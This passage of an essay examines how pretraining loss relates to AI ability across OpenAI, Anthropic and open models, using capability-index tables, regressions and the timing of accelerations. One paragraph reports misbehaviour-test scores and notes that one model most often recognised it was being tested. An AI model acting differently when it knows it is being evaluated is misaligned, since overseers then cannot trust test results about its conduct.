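Maloney and colleagues' solvable model supports this argument because it produced a scaling law from random features that training never adjusted. Barkeshli and colleagues found a power law in an even simpler case, when they trained transformers on random walks in which the only thing to learn was which points were neighbours.

A power law is not evidence of intelligence, but reaching a low loss on real text may still require it. A model can predict a mathematical proof or a working program only partly from pairwise statistics. To lower its loss further, it has to use the logic that connects the steps. The usefulness of a lower loss therefore depends on the text and on how low the loss already is, and we can't tell either from the exponent.

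### How smooth loss becomes uneven ability

Even when a model improves at the skills a task requires, its test scores may not rise smoothly. Many tasks take many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. The table shows a simplified case in which each step has one right answer, the steps are independent, and the model never corrects itself.

| Chance of getting a step right | Loss on each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
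|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 90% | 693 |

The same steady fall in loss can look like a breakthrough or a plateau, depending on the length of the tasks. A test of 100-step problems would show almost no progress in the first row and sudden success by the second. A test of single steps would show a large early gain and then very little improvement.

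Supporters of scaling can use this to answer the complaint that returns are diminishing. Each tenfold reduction in the loss on the decisive steps lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long, even when the reduction is tiny in absolute terms. But this answer assumes that the loss on those steps falls along with the average loss, and a model could lower its average by improving on easier tokens instead.

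Test results are often less orderly than this example. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that scores followed a smooth, predictable trend on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, changed direction, or got worse as the models improved. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also change the trend completely.

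These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that no law predicts which abilities a larger model will gain, but they do not show that ability as a whole is unpredictable. Small models score close to chance on hard tests, so a clear trend on some tasks might appear only at a larger scale. Combining many tests also averages out much of the noise in each one.

### Abilities that arrived with lower loss

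Pachocki's November 2026 post gives evidence that loss still matters. It pairs the losses of OpenAI's base models with what the finished models could do. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a report on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, includes these pairings. By his account, models gained transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below a loss of about 0.80, and began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

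OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before solutions began to appear one after another in the company's internal chat. The long run of failures makes the change more convincing, because OpenAI was already asking questions this hard before it had a better model.

Anthropic's models also made major advances in mathematics as their loss reached new lows. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

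Neither case isolates the effect of pretraining. The models with the lowest loss were also the newest, so they had the most advanced reinforcement learning and could use more computation on each answer. 虎嗅网 reports another OpenAI result with the same limitation. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that the company's agents could complete without help rose from 23% to 46%. Each task would take a human researcher two to four hours.

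A separate OpenAI study provides more direct evidence. Reasoning models usually write out their intermediate steps, and reinforcement learning makes them do this more. The study found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more complex reasoning without writing out the steps. Long written reasoning cannot explain that improvement, though other parts of post-training might.

Consistent with these findings, Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it. He finds it fascinating that a measure of next-token prediction still correlates so well with how good models seem in practice.

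### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan used the Epoch Capabilities Index to show how loosely the two can be connected. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The usual way to build such a scale is to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. For a mathematics index on a matching scale, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula:

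chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The size of a point is arbitrary, and ten points near the top of the scale need not be the same improvement as ten near the bottom.

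The scores below come from Anthropic's own version of the index, as 机器之心 lists them. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Base-model loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
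| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Across the three Sonnets, the score rose by 10.5 points with no measurable change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a limit based only on loss would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

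The same table also contains evidence that lower loss helps. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o is fairer than comparing it with o3, because o3 is a reasoning model and the other two are not. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. Some of those points may come from nine months of improvements in post-training, but the comparison does not support the idea that the lower loss was worthless.

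The cleanest comparison may be between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic post-trained in the same batch. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.006 lower and its score is 2 points higher. The score difference is too small to prove much, since Epoch AI's score of 154 for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, has an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4.

Across the models in that batch (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2), scores on an automated test for misbehaviour fell steadily from 3.19 to 2.67 as the base models became larger and stronger, where lower is better. Kaplan thinks stronger base models generalise better from training in good conduct, but he calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

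According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A developer with a strong base model can usually turn it into a capable product, while a developer with a weaker base may get just as far through reinforcement learning. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable.

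Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so comparisons of scores between the companies are unreliable. Benchmarks also favour skills that developers have chosen to train, so a large rise in score at equal loss could partly reflect training aimed more closely at the kinds of question in the index.

### How much ability rises at a fixed loss

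Ivanov used open models to estimate how much of the recent progress came from outside pretraining. He took 19 reasoning models with an available base model and ability score. They had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the base models' losses on text newer than any of the models' training data, and corrected for differences in tokenisers.

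He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ability score from its base model's loss and its release date. Together they accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as overall progress (interval 35% to 75%).

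About half the progress therefore came with lower loss, and the other half would have happened without it. If this result applied to the leading closed models, a limit on how low loss can go could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since such a limit would push developers to work harder on other ways of improving models.

The effects of lower loss and later release are hard to separate with so few models, because newer models tend to have lower losses. A small change in the sample can therefore shift credit from one to the other. When Ivanov used only one developer's models, for example, the estimate changed more, though 52% was still within the wider error range. Release date also stands in for everything that improved over time, including training data that more closely resembles the benchmarks. The formula also gives every reduction in loss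 the same value whatever the model's post-training, but reinforcement learning may well achieve more with a stronger base model.

Ivanov's rate also leaves out the initial gain from reasoning, because all 19 models could already reason. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in 11 months at almost equal loss, more than three times his yearly figure. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by another 27 points in 19 months. At Ivanov's rate, about 11 of those points would have come without any fall in loss, leaving 16 associated with the fall from 0.902 to 0.761. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate from open models to a closed one and combines two versions of the index.

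### Two accelerations at different times

The timing of progress shows even more clearly that ability can improve separately from loss. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, sped up by about 40% that October. OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed on its plateau throughout this period.

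In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several possible trend lines to earlier models' results on four measures of ability, then checked how well each line predicted later models' results. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the measures. The best description was one straight line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, with a one-off jump between the lines and progress two to three times faster for reasoning models.

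The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each problem and could not use outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning had not focused on. There was also only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that a computer can't check, which is another reason not to treat any index as a measure of general usefulness.

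The industry-wide trend also combines companies whose progress sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but its rate roughly doubled in late 2025.

| Company | When ability sped up | When loss began to fall faster |
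|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mid to late 2024, about 2 times | February 2026, about 7 times |
| Anthropic | Late 2025, about 2 times | Some time after February 2025, about 1.7 times |

At OpenAI, ability began improving faster while the loss was flat. The loss started falling quickly more than a year later, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the ability index at that point. Neither could have happened if a given change in loss always produced the same change in ability.

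Anthropic's case is less clear because both changes could have come at about the same time. According to 虎嗅网, METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as their earlier trend, and it considers AI help with the research a likely cause. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Better pretraining is a third possibility, since the models' loss also fell over this period, and the published figures are consistent with all three explanations.

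### What this does to the dispute

Much of the argument about scaling after 2024 used the trend in pretraining loss as evidence about the trend in ability, or the reverse. Most of the rapid progress of 2025 came from post-training, so it was the wrong evidence for showing that pretraining was not plateauing. Other people mistakenly took the stalled loss as a sign that AI was stalling, when ability was rising faster than before.

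The gains of 2025 therefore do little to support the data view. A heavy tail in the text explains why pretraining loss should keep falling, but that year's models improved mainly for other reasons. The gains don't refute the view either, because improving a model without changing its base doesn't show what a better base would have achieved.

Marcus and the Princeton authors were right that ability does not always improve as loss falls. But GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o, Ivanov's regression and the mathematical results of 2026 all suggest that lower loss still tends to bring more ability. The evidence does not support the limit view's stronger claim that further reductions in loss have stopped being useful.

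How much useful ability a given reduction in loss brings also matters for Ord's argument about cost. He calculates how much compute it takes to lower the loss, but a developer deciding whether to pay for it needs to know what the reduction will make possible. On OpenAI's figures, a fall of 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 brought an improvement many users hardly noticed, while the later fall to 0.76 coincided with solutions to open mathematical problems.

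Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said after seeing OpenAI's chart that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further abilities at lower losses but doesn't know what they will be, and today's tests may not cover them.
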